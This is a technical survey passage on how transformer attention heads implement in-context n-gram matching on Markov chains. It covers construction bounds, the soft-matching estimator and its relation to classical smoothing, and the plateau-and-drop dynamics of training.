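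| Two weighted sums at once | 2 | 2, then 1 | $6S + 3$ | layer normalisation, MLPs optional | 3 |
| One weighted sum, the other derived from it | 2 | 1 | $6S + 3$ | layer normalisation, MLPs | 2 |

The savings in heads and width come partly from using more precision. Rajaraman and colleagues say that, for a sequence of length $T$, the designs with separate blocks need bits in proportion to $\log T$ to keep the error in each probability on the order of $1/T$. For the weighted sums, the number of bits must also grow in proportion to $k$. They say this second figure "should suffice" but do not prove it in full, and Ekbote and colleagues adopt it too.

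All these proofs also simplify the output. They treat the model's final scores as probabilities directly, without the softmax that language models normally apply.

### How few heads and layers would be enough

Rajaraman and colleagues also proved limits for attention-only models. They assume that every head before the last layer attends by position alone, as lag heads do. A layer with $H$ such heads can then multiply the number of tokens at a position by at most $H + 1$: one share from each head and one already there. Their Theorem 6.5 states that no head in layer $L$ can match $k$ tokens exactly if

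$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1} (H_\ell + 1) \le k - 2$$

where $H_\ell$ is the number of heads in layer $\ell$. With one head per layer, this rules out any depth up to $1 + \log_2(k-2)$, so the doubling design is close to the shallowest possible. A two-layer model needs more than $k-3$ heads in its first layer. Since $k$ heads are enough, only $k-2$ and $k-1$ remain undecided.

The inequality is also a guide to combining heads and layers. Two copying layers with two heads each, at lags 1 and 2 in the first layer and lags 3 and 6 in the second, would collect nine tokens, enough to match eight.

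The assumption about position has some support. In a model trained on first-order Markov chains, first-layer attention was almost the same across 100 random sequences. But attention varied more with the input for higher orders, where the bound matters most, so the assumption is least secure there. The bound also applies only to exact matching by a single head, and a model could in principle predict the right frequencies in some other way.

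For a single layer, Theorem 6.1 gives a limit that holds even with MLPs and layer normalisation. If the model has $H$ heads, width $d$ and $p$ bits of precision, and computes three-token conditional frequencies over a three-token vocabulary to within $1/(3T)$, then

$$2pH + dp + 2 \ge T/3$$

Heads and width together have to grow almost in proportion to the length of the text. With 16-bit numbers and a text of 128,000 tokens, $2H + d$ must be at least about 2,700, which is within the range of large models. The theorem does not show that a one-layer model of that size would succeed.

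### What training finds

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them. Rajaraman and colleagues trained standard transformers with one head per layer on random Markov chains. After long training, two-layer models learned chains up to order 4, and three-layer models learned order 8, the highest tested. For attention-only models of the same shape, the bounds rule out exact matching for $k \geq 4$ with two layers and $k \geq 6$ with three. The trained models also had MLPs and layer normalisation, which probably explain the difference, as the constructions suggest. Low loss alone does not show that the models use the same weights as the proofs.

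Ekbote and colleagues looked more closely at a two-layer model with one head per layer, trained on chains of order 3. The first-layer head attended to the last three tokens before each position, with more weight on the older ones and almost none beyond lag 3. The unequal-weight design predicts this pattern, whereas a head that only averaged the three tokens would weight them equally. The second-layer head attended mainly to positions after matching contexts. The attention maps do not show whether the MLP reconstructs the query's sum as the proof describes.

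Less has been proved about training. Ekbote and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds the matching circuit, but their proof covers only $k = 1$ and a reduced model, where they train the positional scores and one attention scale and keep all other parameters fixed near their best values. The evidence on how training reaches longer matches is still mostly experimental.

### Gathering tokens to look up a stored table

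Copying heads can also be used without matching. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, study classical $n$-gram models stored in the weights. The transformer gathers the last $n-1$ tokens and uses them to look up the next-token probabilities. A single layer is enough because the transformer doesn't search the context for an earlier copy of those tokens. This result is consistent with the one-layer limit, which concerns frequencies estimated from the context.

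Their gathering methods are similar to the ones above. They assume hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring positions, and prove that either one layer with $n-1$ heads (Theorem 3.1) or $n-1$ layers with one head each (Theorem 3.2) is enough. In the multi-layer version, every head copies from the position just before. One layer with one head also works, but it needs more complex processing after the attention step and a number of bits proportional to the length of the text (Theorem 3.3).

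The table needs far more dimensions than a head that matches tokens in the context, because it has a separate entry for every possible context. In the first two constructions, the final vector has about $S^{n-1}$ dimensions, which is 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of $S = 50{,}000$ tokens and $n = 3$. A head that matches two tokens in the context needs only a few blocks of dimensions, each the size of the vocabulary, because the successors are already in the text.

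Svete and Cotterell present these constructions as proofs of what is possible and do not claim that trained models use them. They also conclude that researchers cannot determine whether a transformer has learned an $n$-gram model from the positions its individual heads attend to. The same caution applies to long-prefix matching, because a lag-1 head and a lag-2 head in a trained model could feed a stored table, a matching head or both. To show that the model matches two tokens in context, researchers also have to find a later head whose attention depends on whether both tokens agree.

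## How exact and partial matches are weighed

A matching head needs the copying heads' output to score earlier positions. The attention weights that those scores produce determine how much a partial match counts relative to a full one.

In the design with one copying head for each lag, a match at place $r$ (where $r = 1$ is the latest token) adds $\beta_r$ to a position's score. The softmax exponentiates the score, so the match multiplies the position's weight by $e^{\beta_r}$, which is about 7.4 if $\beta_r = 2$ and about 148 if $\beta_r = 5$.

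### The soft-matching estimator

The head's output is a weighted vote in which each position votes for the token it holds. Positions that agree with the current context at the same places have equal weight, so D'Angelo and colleagues group them by match mask, the set of places that agree. For each mask $M$:

- $N_M$ is the number of candidate positions with exactly this mask
- $N_M(b)$ is the number of those positions that hold token $b$
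- $\beta_M = \sum_{r \in M} \beta_r$ is their score, which is 0 for the empty mask

Adding up the votes for $b$ and dividing by all the votes gives

$$\hat{P}(b) = \frac{\sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M(b)}{\sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M}$$

The sums run over all $2^k$ subsets of the $k$ compared places, including the empty set. Positions where nothing matches therefore also contribute, with weight $e^0 = 1$.

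A BOS token, the fixed marker at the start of the text, adds one more position to attend to. The construction gives it a score $\kappa$ that doesn't depend on the text, and a vector with $1/S$ in every entry, where $S$ is the vocabulary size. A head that attends to it therefore copies a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The full estimator is

$$\hat{P}(b) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/S + \sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M(b)}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M}$$

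This is equation 8 of the paper, and Proposition 3.1 shows that a two-layer disentangled transformer can compute it. Without a BOS token, the terms with $\kappa$ disappear.

### How $\beta$ changes the prediction

The running example is A B C D B A A B, with $k = 2$, no BOS token and both $\beta$s equal to 2. The full match, C at position 3, has weight $e^4 \approx 54.6$. The two partial matches, A at position 6 and B at position 8, have weight $e^2 \approx 7.4$ each. The other three candidates, D, B and A, match nothing and have weight 1 each. Adding the weights for each token gives 54.6 for C, 8.4 each for A and B, and 1 for D. Dividing by the total of 72.4 gives C a probability of about 0.75, A and B about 0.12 each, and D about 0.01.

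Changing $\beta$ while keeping the text the same gives:

| $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ | C | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.467 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.754 | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.007 | 0.007 | < 0.001 |

At zero, the head ignores the context and predicts each token with probability equal to its frequency among the candidate positions. At 5, the result is nearly the same as counting only exact matches.

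As $\beta$ grows, the head approaches exact counting. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the estimator by $e^{k\beta}$ gives a full match weight 1 and a position that agrees at only $m$ of the $k$ places weight $e^{-(k-m)\beta}$, which shrinks to zero. In the limit, only full matches contribute, and the head computes the conditional $k$-gram model.

This limit assumes at least one full match. Without one, plain counting divides by zero, but the softmax still distributes attention. With equal $\beta$s, the attention goes to the positions with the most matching tokens. If no position has any matching tokens, all candidates get equal weight and the head predicts token frequencies again.

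### Partial matches mix context lengths

When all $\beta$s are equal, D'Angelo and colleagues rewrite the estimator as a mixture of simpler predictors. Let $\gamma = e^\beta - 1$. A position that agrees at $m$ places has weight

$$e^{\beta m} = (1 + \gamma)^m = \sum_{i=0}^{m} \binom{m}{i} \gamma^i$$

by the binomial theorem. The weight is therefore a sum with one term for every subset of the agreeing places. A full two-token match contributes 1 as a position in the text, $\gamma$ for each of its two single-token matches, and $\gamma^2$ for the pair. Let $K_M(b)$ be the number of candidates that hold $b$ and agree at least at the places in $M$, and let $K_M$ be the same count for all tokens together. Then

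$$\hat{P}(b) = \frac{\sum_{M} \gamma^{|M|} K_M(b)}{\sum_{M} \gamma^{|M|} K_M}$$

In the running example with $\beta = 2$, $\gamma$ is about 6.4, and the mixture has three parts:

| Tokens required to match | Share of the prediction | C | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, either place | 0.35 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.08 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

If there were no match at position 3, the first row would be absent and the other two would determine the result, without a separate fallback rule.

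The shares depend on how many matches the text contains, but a longer text does not by itself move the head towards exact counting. If all contexts are about equally common, exact and partial matches accumulate in fixed proportion. In a long text, the exact-match predictor's share approaches

$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{\gamma + S}\right)^k$$

With five tokens, $k = 2$ and $\beta = 2$, that share is about 31%, and raising $\beta$ to 5 increases it to about 94%. A head with a fixed, moderate $\beta$ therefore keeps mixing in predictions from shorter contexts even when there are enough exact matches to predict the next token without them.

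The best $\beta$ should consequently increase with the length of the text, $T$. D'Angelo and colleagues derive an approximate value by requiring the shorter-context terms to add, on average, the equivalent of $\alpha$ extra observations of every token:

$$\beta \approx \ln\left(1 + \frac{S}{\left(1 + \frac{\alpha S^{k+1}}{T - k - 1}\right)^{1/k} - 1}\right)$$

For five tokens, $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, this gives about 1.6 at a length of 32 tokens, 2.0 at 64, 2.6 at 128 and 4.4 at 1,024. The derivation replaces several random counts with their averages and treats all contexts as equally common, which the paper calls a coarse approximation for higher orders.

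### The BOS token adds pseudo-counts

A pseudo-count is an imaginary observation that a predictor adds to the real ones. Classical additive smoothing, or add-$\alpha$ smoothing, gives every possible successor $\alpha$ pseudo-counts so that no token has zero probability.

The BOS token can do the same for a head that otherwise counts only exact matches. Set its score to $\kappa = k\beta + \ln(\alpha S)$. Its attention weight is then $\alpha S$ times that of a full match, and its vector spreads this evenly over $S$ tokens, which amounts to $\alpha$ extra matches for each. As $\beta$ grows, partial matches drop out and the estimator becomes

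$$\hat{P}(b) = \frac{N(b) + \alpha}{N + \alpha S}$$

where $N$ counts the exact matches and $N(b)$ those followed by $b$. If the vocabulary in the running example consists of just A, B, C and D, and $\alpha = 1$, C gets 2/5 and each of the others gets 1/5.

Partial matches and the BOS token both soften the prediction, but their effects change differently as the text grows. The BOS token's weight is fixed, so its influence fades as exact matches accumulate, without any adjustment for length. With four tokens and $\alpha = 1$, it has 80% of the attention after one exact match but less than 4% after a hundred.

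Partial matches and the BOS token also differ in which tokens they favour. Partial matches can only support tokens that occur among the candidate positions, so if the vocabulary also contained E, the estimator without BOS would give it zero probability at any $\beta$. The BOS token would give E the same nonzero probability as any other token without an exact match. If no full match exists, a head with very large $\beta$ and this setting of $\kappa$ attends almost entirely to BOS and predicts a uniform distribution, even when good one-token matches are available.

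This form of smoothing depends on using the head's output directly as probabilities, as the construction does. In a language model that produces logits, when a head attends to BOS and copies almost nothing, other components determine the prediction.

### When an additive score looks like a threshold

Competition from the BOS token can also make a graded score behave like an all-or-nothing rule. The following numbers are the author's own illustration and do not come from a trained model. Suppose BOS has a score of 6, every matching token adds 4, and there is only one matching position. Ignoring all other positions, the attention to a match of $n$ tokens is

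$$\frac{e^{4n}}{e^{4n} + e^{6}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{6 - 4n}}$$

The last column below adds 1,000 unrelated positions with a score of 0.

| Matching tokens | Score | Attention to the match | Attention with 1,000 unrelated positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.002 | < 0.001 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.998 | 0.99 |

The second matching token adds exactly as much to this head's score as the first. Attention jumps with the second matching token because a one-token match scores below BOS and a two-token match scores above it, so someone who saw only the attention weights might conclude that the head requires two matching tokens. Head 5.1 in GPT-2 Small, which responds sharply to two-token matches, could work this way.

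The scores before the softmax would distinguish the two explanations. Under an additive rule, a match on a given token adds a fixed amount to the score, whether or not the other tokens match. If the head truly required both tokens to match, neither would raise the score alone. An additive head should also respond less to a match as the number of unrelated positions grows, because together they take attention away from the match, just as BOS does.

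### Comparison with classical smoothing

Researchers who built $n$-gram language models faced the same sparse counts decades earlier. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing mixes estimates from contexts of different lengths, using weights that add up to one:

$$P_{\text{JM}}(b) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \lambda_i\, \hat{p}_i(b)$$

Here $\hat{p}_i(b)$ is the frequency with which $b$ followed earlier copies of the latest $i$ tokens. D'Angelo and colleagues identify two differences between the transformer's soft-matching estimator and Jelinek–Mercer smoothing. The transformer's weights depend on the matches in the current sequence, whereas the Jelinek–Mercer weights $\lambda_i$ are the same for all texts. The transformer also counts matches with gaps, while Jelinek–Mercer uses only unbroken runs of the latest tokens.

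In the running example, if Jelinek–Mercer smoothing used the same candidate positions and the same three shares as the soft matcher (0.56, 0.35 and 0.08), C would still get 0.75. But A would get 0.20 and B only 0.03, because the only match that supports B has a gap.

The difference in weights is smaller in practice than the formula suggests. Chen and Goodman (1996), in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, describe a standard version that groups contexts by how often they occurred in the training data and fits a separate weight for each group, so the model can rely more on the counts for common contexts. The classical method still fits its weights on held-out text, whereas the transformer's weights follow from $\beta$ and the matches in its context. Classical models have also used contexts with gaps. *A Generalized Language Model as the Combination of Skipped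 n-grams* (2014) combines word-skipping $n$-grams with Kneser–Ney smoothing, another classical method, and cites earlier experiments that mixed gapped contexts into a 5-gram model.

One of the smoothing formulas that Chen and Goodman discuss is an even closer relative. It adds pseudo-counts in proportion to the prediction from the next shorter context:

$$P(b \mid \text{context}) = \frac{c(b) + a\, P(b \mid \text{shorter context})}{c + a}$$

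where $c$ is the number of times the context occurred, $c(b)$ is the number of times $b$ followed it, and $a$ is the total number of pseudo-counts. Partial matches play a similar role in the soft matcher, since they add to the exact counts according to what followed similar contexts. But with a fixed $a$, the pseudo-counts matter less as real observations accumulate, while the transformer's partial matches keep growing with the text unless $\beta$ increases.

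D'Angelo and colleagues describe the limit of large $\beta$ as the selection rule of Katz back-off, except for gapped matches. When the $\beta$s are equal, a gapped match counts as much as an unbroken one of the same size. If each $\beta_r$ were larger than the sum of all the $\beta$s for older tokens, the longest unbroken match would win, and gapped matches would only break ties.

Katz's full method also differs from hard attention when an exact match exists. As *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (2024) explains, it reduces small counts and uses the shorter context to assign probability to unseen successors. After one exact match, it would usually leave some probability for tokens other than C, while hard attention would leave none.

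Additive smoothing, the method that BOS can implement, performed poorly in Chen and Goodman's experiments on newspaper text and the mixed-genre Brown corpus, while Katz and Jelinek–Mercer smoothing consistently did well. One reason is that additive smoothing treats all unseen successors alike. If neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou" occurs in the data, it makes them equally likely, even though "the" is far more common. Partial matches preserve this difference because they use the frequencies of tokens in the text.

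### What trained transformers learn

D'Angelo and colleagues tested the estimator on Markov chains of order 2 with five tokens. Each sequence had its own randomly drawn next-token distribution for each of the 25 contexts, and the experiments used two ways of drawing them:

- **Independent prior.** Each context gets its own draw from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha = 1$, which makes every probability distribution over the five tokens equally likely. What follows one context says nothing about what follows another. The best possible predictor is add-one smoothing of the exact counts.
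- **Hierarchical prior.** Each two-token context gets a distribution centred on one shared by all contexts with the same latest token, and those shared distributions are centred on a common base. Contexts that end in the same token therefore tend to have similar successors.

The experiments compared the hand-built construction with the disentangled and standard transformers trained for a million steps to predict the final token. They measured error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true next-token distribution, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

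Under the independent prior and without BOS, the construction with $\beta = 100$ performed like exact counting and had large errors on short sequences. With $\beta$ set by the length formula, it came close to the best possible predictor, and trained transformers learned similar behaviour. Partial matches can help even though they carry no information about the current context under this prior. The tokens that follow them are pooled from many unrelated contexts and are close to uniform on average, so they can stand in for the missing pseudo-counts. A head that attends to partial matches may therefore be using them only to avoid overconfidence.

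Adding BOS removed the need for this. The construction came close to the optimum even with $\beta = 100$, and the trained models attended to exact matches and BOS, as the theory predicts. Under the hierarchical prior, the models used partial matches even when BOS was available. This contrast is the paper's most informative result, because BOS was available in both cases and the models spread their attention over partial matches only where those matches carried information.

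Under the hierarchical prior, all three kinds of model performed about equally well, and clearly better than add-$\alpha$ smoothing with any fixed $\alpha$ tested. The construction had only two trainable parameters in this case, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, so soft matching accounts for most of the fully trained models' performance on this task.

The learned weights had $\beta_1 > \beta_2$, so agreement on the latest token counted for more than agreement on the older one. This fits the prior, in which contexts with the same latest token share a common centre and contexts with only the same older token generally do not. Changing the weights in the running example from 2 and 2 to 3 and 1 leaves the score of the full match at 4, but raises A from 0.12 to 0.26 and lowers B to 0.05.

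Some of the circuit was in place before training. In the model trained without BOS whose weights appear in the paper's appendix, the first layer started as copying heads, although training could change them. The experiments also fixed the BOS vector at its uniform value. These models are better evidence of how the matching layer learns to weigh contexts than of how a transformer develops the whole circuit.

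The comparison under the hierarchical prior also lacks the best possible predictor, which has no simple formula there. The experiments used only add-$\alpha$ baselines, which cannot use information from similar contexts. Feder and Urbanke (2026) point out in *Learning Source Structure* that the paper compares transformers with count-based baselines, whereas their own experiments compute the full Bayesian prediction for a different family of sources.

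Those experiments used first-order chains with up to 64 tokens. In one family, a shared base distribution influenced what followed every token. When the current token was new, so that even a one-token match was impossible, eight-layer transformers came within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian prediction at every tested setting. A predictor based on token counts alone sometimes did much worse. In the setting with the most concentrated successors, it was about 0.21 bits worse than the Bayesian prediction after 64 tokens, compared with about 0.01 bits for the transformer. In another family without a shared base, the transformers correctly predicted an almost uniform distribution after new tokens. Feder and Urbanke make no claim about the attention circuits behind these results. But the results suggest that larger models can use information from other contexts more effectively than by falling back on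 token frequencies, which is all that soft matching offers when no earlier context matches.

### How far the estimator reaches

The theory explains why the trained heads compare tokens for equality, but it relies on a symmetry in the synthetic data, where relabelling the five tokens leaves the distribution of sequences unchanged. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that under idealised training from a symmetric starting point, with the copying heads in place, the matching head can only learn to test whether tokens are equal. The proof still allows the head to compare tokens at different places, such as the latest token in one context with the older token in another, although the trained models mainly compared corresponding places. Natural language has no such symmetry, so a head trained on it may give more weight to a match on a rare word than on "the", or accept similar words as matches.

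There is also no proof of which values of $\beta$ and $\kappa$ are best for either prior. The length formula is an approximation, and the explanation of why $\beta_1$ exceeds $\beta_2$ interprets a learned pattern without showing that the pattern is optimal. Chen and Goodman found that poor parameter choices could badly hurt classical smoothing methods and that the best choices depended on the amount of data, so the question matters in practice.

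Another limitation is that every chain had order 2. The mixture weights depend on how often contexts match, not on whether longer matches predict better. If half the sequences had order 1 and half had order 2, the older token would be useless for the order-1 sequences and essential for the others, so no single value of $\beta_2$ would suit both. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained two-layer transformers on such mixtures, including one of orders 1 and 3. According to Feder and Urbanke, it explains how models choose an order using Bayesian weights that balance fit to the sequence against complexity. A soft-matching head with fixed $\beta$s cannot make that choice by itself, so another part of the model would have to adjust how much the older tokens count.

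## How longer matching is learned

Small transformers trained on Markov chains usually learn to use a short prefix before a longer one. The loss stays almost flat for a long time at each length, then drops suddenly when the model begins to use one more token. Training can stall at a shorter match because no small change to a single part of the circuit improves the predictions much.

### A new chain for every sequence

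Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained transformers on sequences that were each generated by a different Markov chain with randomly drawn transition probabilities. Memorising one chain's probabilities would not help with the next sequence, so a model has to estimate them from earlier tokens in the same sequence.

A model can do this with prefixes of different lengths. On the running example, A B C D B A A B, simple counting gives these predictions:

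| Strategy | Prefix length | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Bigram | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Trigram | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The names follow classical numbering, and all three strategies count tokens in the current sequence. If the next token depends on the previous two, the unigram and bigram strategies are sub-n-gram predictors because they use less of the context than the next token depends on.

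### Plateaus and sudden drops

Edelman and colleagues first used chains of order 1, where a one-token match is enough. The loss of their two-layer, attention-only models fell quickly to the level of the unigram strategy, stayed near it for a long time, and then fell quickly to almost the best possible value. Ten models with different random seeds all showed this pattern, but the drops came at different times. One-layer models never did noticeably better than the unigram strategy, even with eight times as much training.

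Different predictions can have the same average loss, so a loss near the unigram level does not prove that a model uses unigram counts. The team therefore used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the model's predicted distribution at the last token with each strategy's distribution. On the plateau, the model was much closer to the unigram strategy than to the bigram strategy. At the second drop in loss, it moved away from the unigram strategy and towards the bigram strategy. Attention maps from the end of training showed a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second.

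The experiment on longer matching trained attention-only models with three heads in each layer on 200-token sequences from Markov chains of order 2. The models' predictions went through four stages, from uniform to unigram, bigram and finally trigram. The loss stayed nearly flat for long periods, dropped suddenly between stages, and ended close to the best possible value.

Models with one head per layer never learned to do better than the bigram strategy in training. They may still be able to implement a two-token match, since the lower bounds for attention-only models do not rule it out. Rajaraman and colleagues' single-head models learned longer contexts, but those had MLPs and layer normalisation.

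For the trigram experiment, the paper reports only losses and similarities between predictions, not attention maps. These results are good evidence that the model used longer contexts at each stage, but weak evidence of how it gathered the tokens.

Edelman and colleagues also asked whether the unigram stage helps a model reach the bigram stage. They trained models on two-token chains in which unigram counts carried little or no information, then tested them on the original chains. These models learned the bigram strategy faster and without a long plateau. The simpler unigram solution therefore seems to delay the better bigram one. They report no similar test of whether the bigram solution delays the trigram solution.

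### Why a shorter match gives almost no gradient

In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) explain the plateaus by showing that the gradient, the vector of slopes that training follows to reduce the loss, nearly vanishes when a model correctly implements a shorter match.

Let $p_\theta(b)$ be the model's probability for token $b$, and let $p(b \mid x)$ be the true probability given the whole sequence $x$. The gradient of the average cross-entropy loss is

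$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_b \big(p_\theta(b) - p(b \mid x)\big)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(b)\right]$$

The first factor is the prediction error. The second is how the log-probability of $b$ changes when the weights change slightly. The average is over all chains and all sequences from them.

Suppose that in one chain C always follows A B, A always follows D B, and the two contexts are equally common. A model that matches only the latest token gives A and C probability 1/2 each after any B. Its errors are:

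| Context | Error for A | Error for C |
|---|---|---|
| A B | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| D B | −1/2 | +1/2 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

Each prediction is poor, but the errors cancel on average. They also cancel in the gradient if $\nabla \log p_\theta(b)$ is the same in both contexts. This holds if the model has no access to the older token, because a small change in the weights then affects its predictions after A B and D B equally. Raising the probability of C would help in the first context as much as it hurts in the second.

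Proposition 3.2 of the paper states this in general. If the model's response to small weight changes depends only on the chain and the last $m$ tokens, and the model predicts the correct probabilities given those $m$ tokens, the gradient is exactly zero. The model may still be far from the best possible predictor.

Theorem 4.1 applies the proposition to a hand-built transformer that matches $m$ tokens by counting. (The paper calls this a $k$-gram estimator, with $k = m + 1$.) Let $p_m$ be the true next-token distribution given the last $m$ tokens, $\hat{p}_m$ the frequencies after earlier copies of those tokens, $T$ the sequence length and $c$ a number that scales the attention scores. The size of the gradient is then

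$$\|\nabla L\| = \sqrt{c}\; \mathbb{E}\left[O\big(\|p_m - \hat{p}_m\|^2\big)\right] + O\big(T\sqrt{c}\, e^{-c}\big)$$

The first term comes from errors in the estimated frequencies and shrinks as the text gets longer. The second comes from attention that leaks to positions without a match and shrinks as the scores get larger. Both vanish as $T$ and $c$ go to infinity with $c$ proportional to $T$. When $T$ and $c$ are finite, a small gradient generally remains, so Varre and colleagues call these solutions "near-stationary".

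According to the paper, the frequency error falls exponentially with $T$. This looks too fast, since the squared error of an estimated frequency normally falls in proportion to $1/T$. At that rate, with $c$ proportional to $T$, the first term would fall only as $1/\sqrt{T}$, but it would still vanish.

The theorem assumes a simplified two-layer disentangled transformer with orthogonal token embeddings. The first-layer heads attend by position alone. The second layer has one head with a fixed value matrix, and that head's output is used directly as the probabilities. The loss is averaged over all possible data, without regularisation. An appendix sketches an extension to a more standard transformer, where an MLP computes the logarithms that the final softmax needs.

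The result describes points in the space of weights, but it does not prove that training will reach them, or show how long training would stay there or how it would leave. For one-token induction, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives, under simplifying assumptions, that the time an induction head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length.

### Why the copying and matching heads must change together

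In the hand-built one-token solution, the lag-2 head writes nothing and the matching head ignores the part of the residual stream where that head would write. The appendix to Varre and colleagues' paper works out the gradient for each set of weights:

- **Where the lag-2 head attends.** Its value matrix is zero, so it copies nothing wherever it attends. Moving its attention changes nothing.
- **What the lag-2 head copies.** The matching head does not read its output, so copying a token changes nothing either.
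- **What the matching head compares.** The lag-2 block is empty at every position, so giving it more weight in the comparison has no effect.

A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how this produces a plateau and then a sudden drop. Let $g$ be the strength with which the lag-2 head copies and $\beta_2$ the weight that the matching head gives to the result. The attention score is

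$$s_{ij} = \beta_1\, \mathbf{1}[x_i = x_{j-1}] + g\beta_2\, \mathbf{1}[x_{i-1} = x_{j-2}]$$

The older token affects the score only through the product $g\beta_2$. Near the one-token solution, the loss is roughly $L_0 - a\,g\beta_2$, where $a$ is a positive number that measures how useful the older token is. The slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = -a\beta_2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_2} = -a g$$

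Copying more strongly does not reduce the loss while $\beta_2$ is zero, and neither does weighting the copy more heavily while $g$ is zero. Increasing both together does reduce it, so in this approximation the one-token solution is a saddle point rather than a minimum.

Real models start with small random weights, so neither number is likely to be exactly zero. If both start at 0.01, gradient descent makes them grow exponentially, each at a rate proportional to the other. The product $g\beta_2$ has to rise from 0.0001 to 1. It reaches only 0.01 after half the time this takes and 0.1 after three quarters, so most of the improvement comes near the end. The approximation fails once the product is large, and the experiments used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, so the calculation explains the shape of the curve but not its timing.

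Edelman and colleagues found a similar dependence between layers for one-token matching. They analysed a minimal model with one set of weights for lags and another for comparing tokens. The weights within each set started equal, and the model was trained on chains with two tokens. After one step of gradient descent, the comparison weights had grown about four times as much for identical tokens as for different ones. The lag weights had not yet received a useful signal, and the weight for the current position was the largest. The weight for lag 1 became the largest only after the second step, when the comparison already favoured identical tokens. The result is specific to this model and its starting point, but it shows how one layer's learning signal can depend on progress in the other.

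The analysis also shows that a useful lag can strengthen others that the final solution does not need. Lags 3, 5 and so on grew along with lag 1. The team saw the same pattern in real transformers shortly before the drop in loss. In a two-token chain that tends to repeat or to alternate, tokens three apart are related in the same direction as neighbours, but more weakly. So attention to lag 3 during training is not enough to show that a model is learning a three-token match.

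### How the heads changed during training

Varre and colleagues trained their simplified transformer on order-2 chains with five tokens, using sequences of 32 tokens and two first-layer heads. The attention maps at the plateaus were:

| Stage | First head | Second head | Predictions resemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plateau | all earlier tokens equally | all earlier tokens equally | unigram |
| Second plateau | lag 1 | lag 1 | bigram |
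| End of training | lag 1 | lag 2 | trigram |

In a separate run on order-3 chains, the loss levelled off near the values for the unigram, bigram, trigram and 4-gram strategies in turn. Attention-only transformers with an ordinary residual stream also went through the stages on order-2 chains, although sometimes one head was already copying from lag 1 before the other had formed.

At the second plateau, the spare head was not silent, as it is in the main construction. It duplicated the lag-1 head. Varre and colleagues say that their proof extends to such solutions by symmetry. In this case, the two parts can even interfere with each other. Suppose that the matching head compares the current token with what both heads copied. In the running example, the current token is B and the one before it is A:

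| Change | New comparison | Positions that match |
|---|---|---|
| Only the second head moves to lag 2 | B with the token two before the candidate | 4 (D) and 7 (A) |
| Only the matching head changes its comparison | A with the token just before the candidate | 2 (B), 7 (A) and 8 (B) |
| Both change | A with the token two before the candidate | 3 (C) and 8 (B) |

The two changes together raise the score of C at position 3, the only full match, but neither does so alone. The score at position 8 also rises, but that position matches only the older token.

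Across five random seeds, no model attended to lag 2 before lag 1. The experiments drew the probabilities for every context independently, which makes the older token as informative as the latest one, so the order more likely comes from the circuit than from the data. To match the latest token, a model needs only one copied token, $x_{j-1}$, since the query already contains $x_i$. To match only the older token, it needs both $x_{i-1}$ for the query and $x_{j-2}$ for the key. Varre and colleagues conjecture much the same reason.

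They also recorded the size of the gradient during training. It stayed low on the plateaus and rose sharply at the transitions, as the theory predicts. But the theorem concerns very long sequences, and the sequences in the experiments had 128 tokens or fewer. They note that it is unclear which estimator a transformer learns at finite lengths, so "bigram stage" is an approximate description.

Models with MLP layers had only one intermediate plateau, at the unigram level, before a single head began to attend to both lag 1 and lag 2. This resembles the design in which one head gathers several tokens with unequal weights. It also shows that a model can learn a two-token match without first going through a bigram stage. This exception is important because nearly all large language models have MLP layers.

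### Learning which lags to compare

The relevant tokens need not be the most recent ones. In some chains, the next token might depend only on the tokens two and four positions before it. A model then has to learn which tokens to compare as well as how to copy them.

*Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) studies how transformers learn a "generalized induction head" for higher-order Markov chains. According to Varre and colleagues, the paper's model has a feed-forward layer that selects the tokens to compare. They add that the model is trained in three separate stages and that different heads already attend to different tokens when training starts.

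This starting point removes most of the difficulty described above, since no head has to move from lag 1 to lag 2. The analysis therefore applies to how a model selects among lags its heads already cover. It cannot explain why attention-only models pass through a bigram plateau, and Varre and colleagues make the same point. D'Angelo and colleagues' models had a similar advantage, because their first layers began as copying heads.

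### Whether language models learn in the same order

Some evidence suggests that models trained on text learn in a similar order. Varre and colleagues cite Nguyen's *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024), which found that language models first capture simple n-gram patterns and then more complex ones. Edelman and colleagues mention concurrent work in which transformers trained on language learned in stages, but leave open how far their own findings extend to natural text.

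Different circuits can produce the same order of stages, so the order alone does not show which circuit a model has learned. A language model can store n-gram tables in its weights, and could learn common two-word patterns before three-word patterns without searching the context for a match. Even on Markov chains, where stored tables are useless, models learned to make trigram predictions either with one head for each lag or with a single head that covered both lags.

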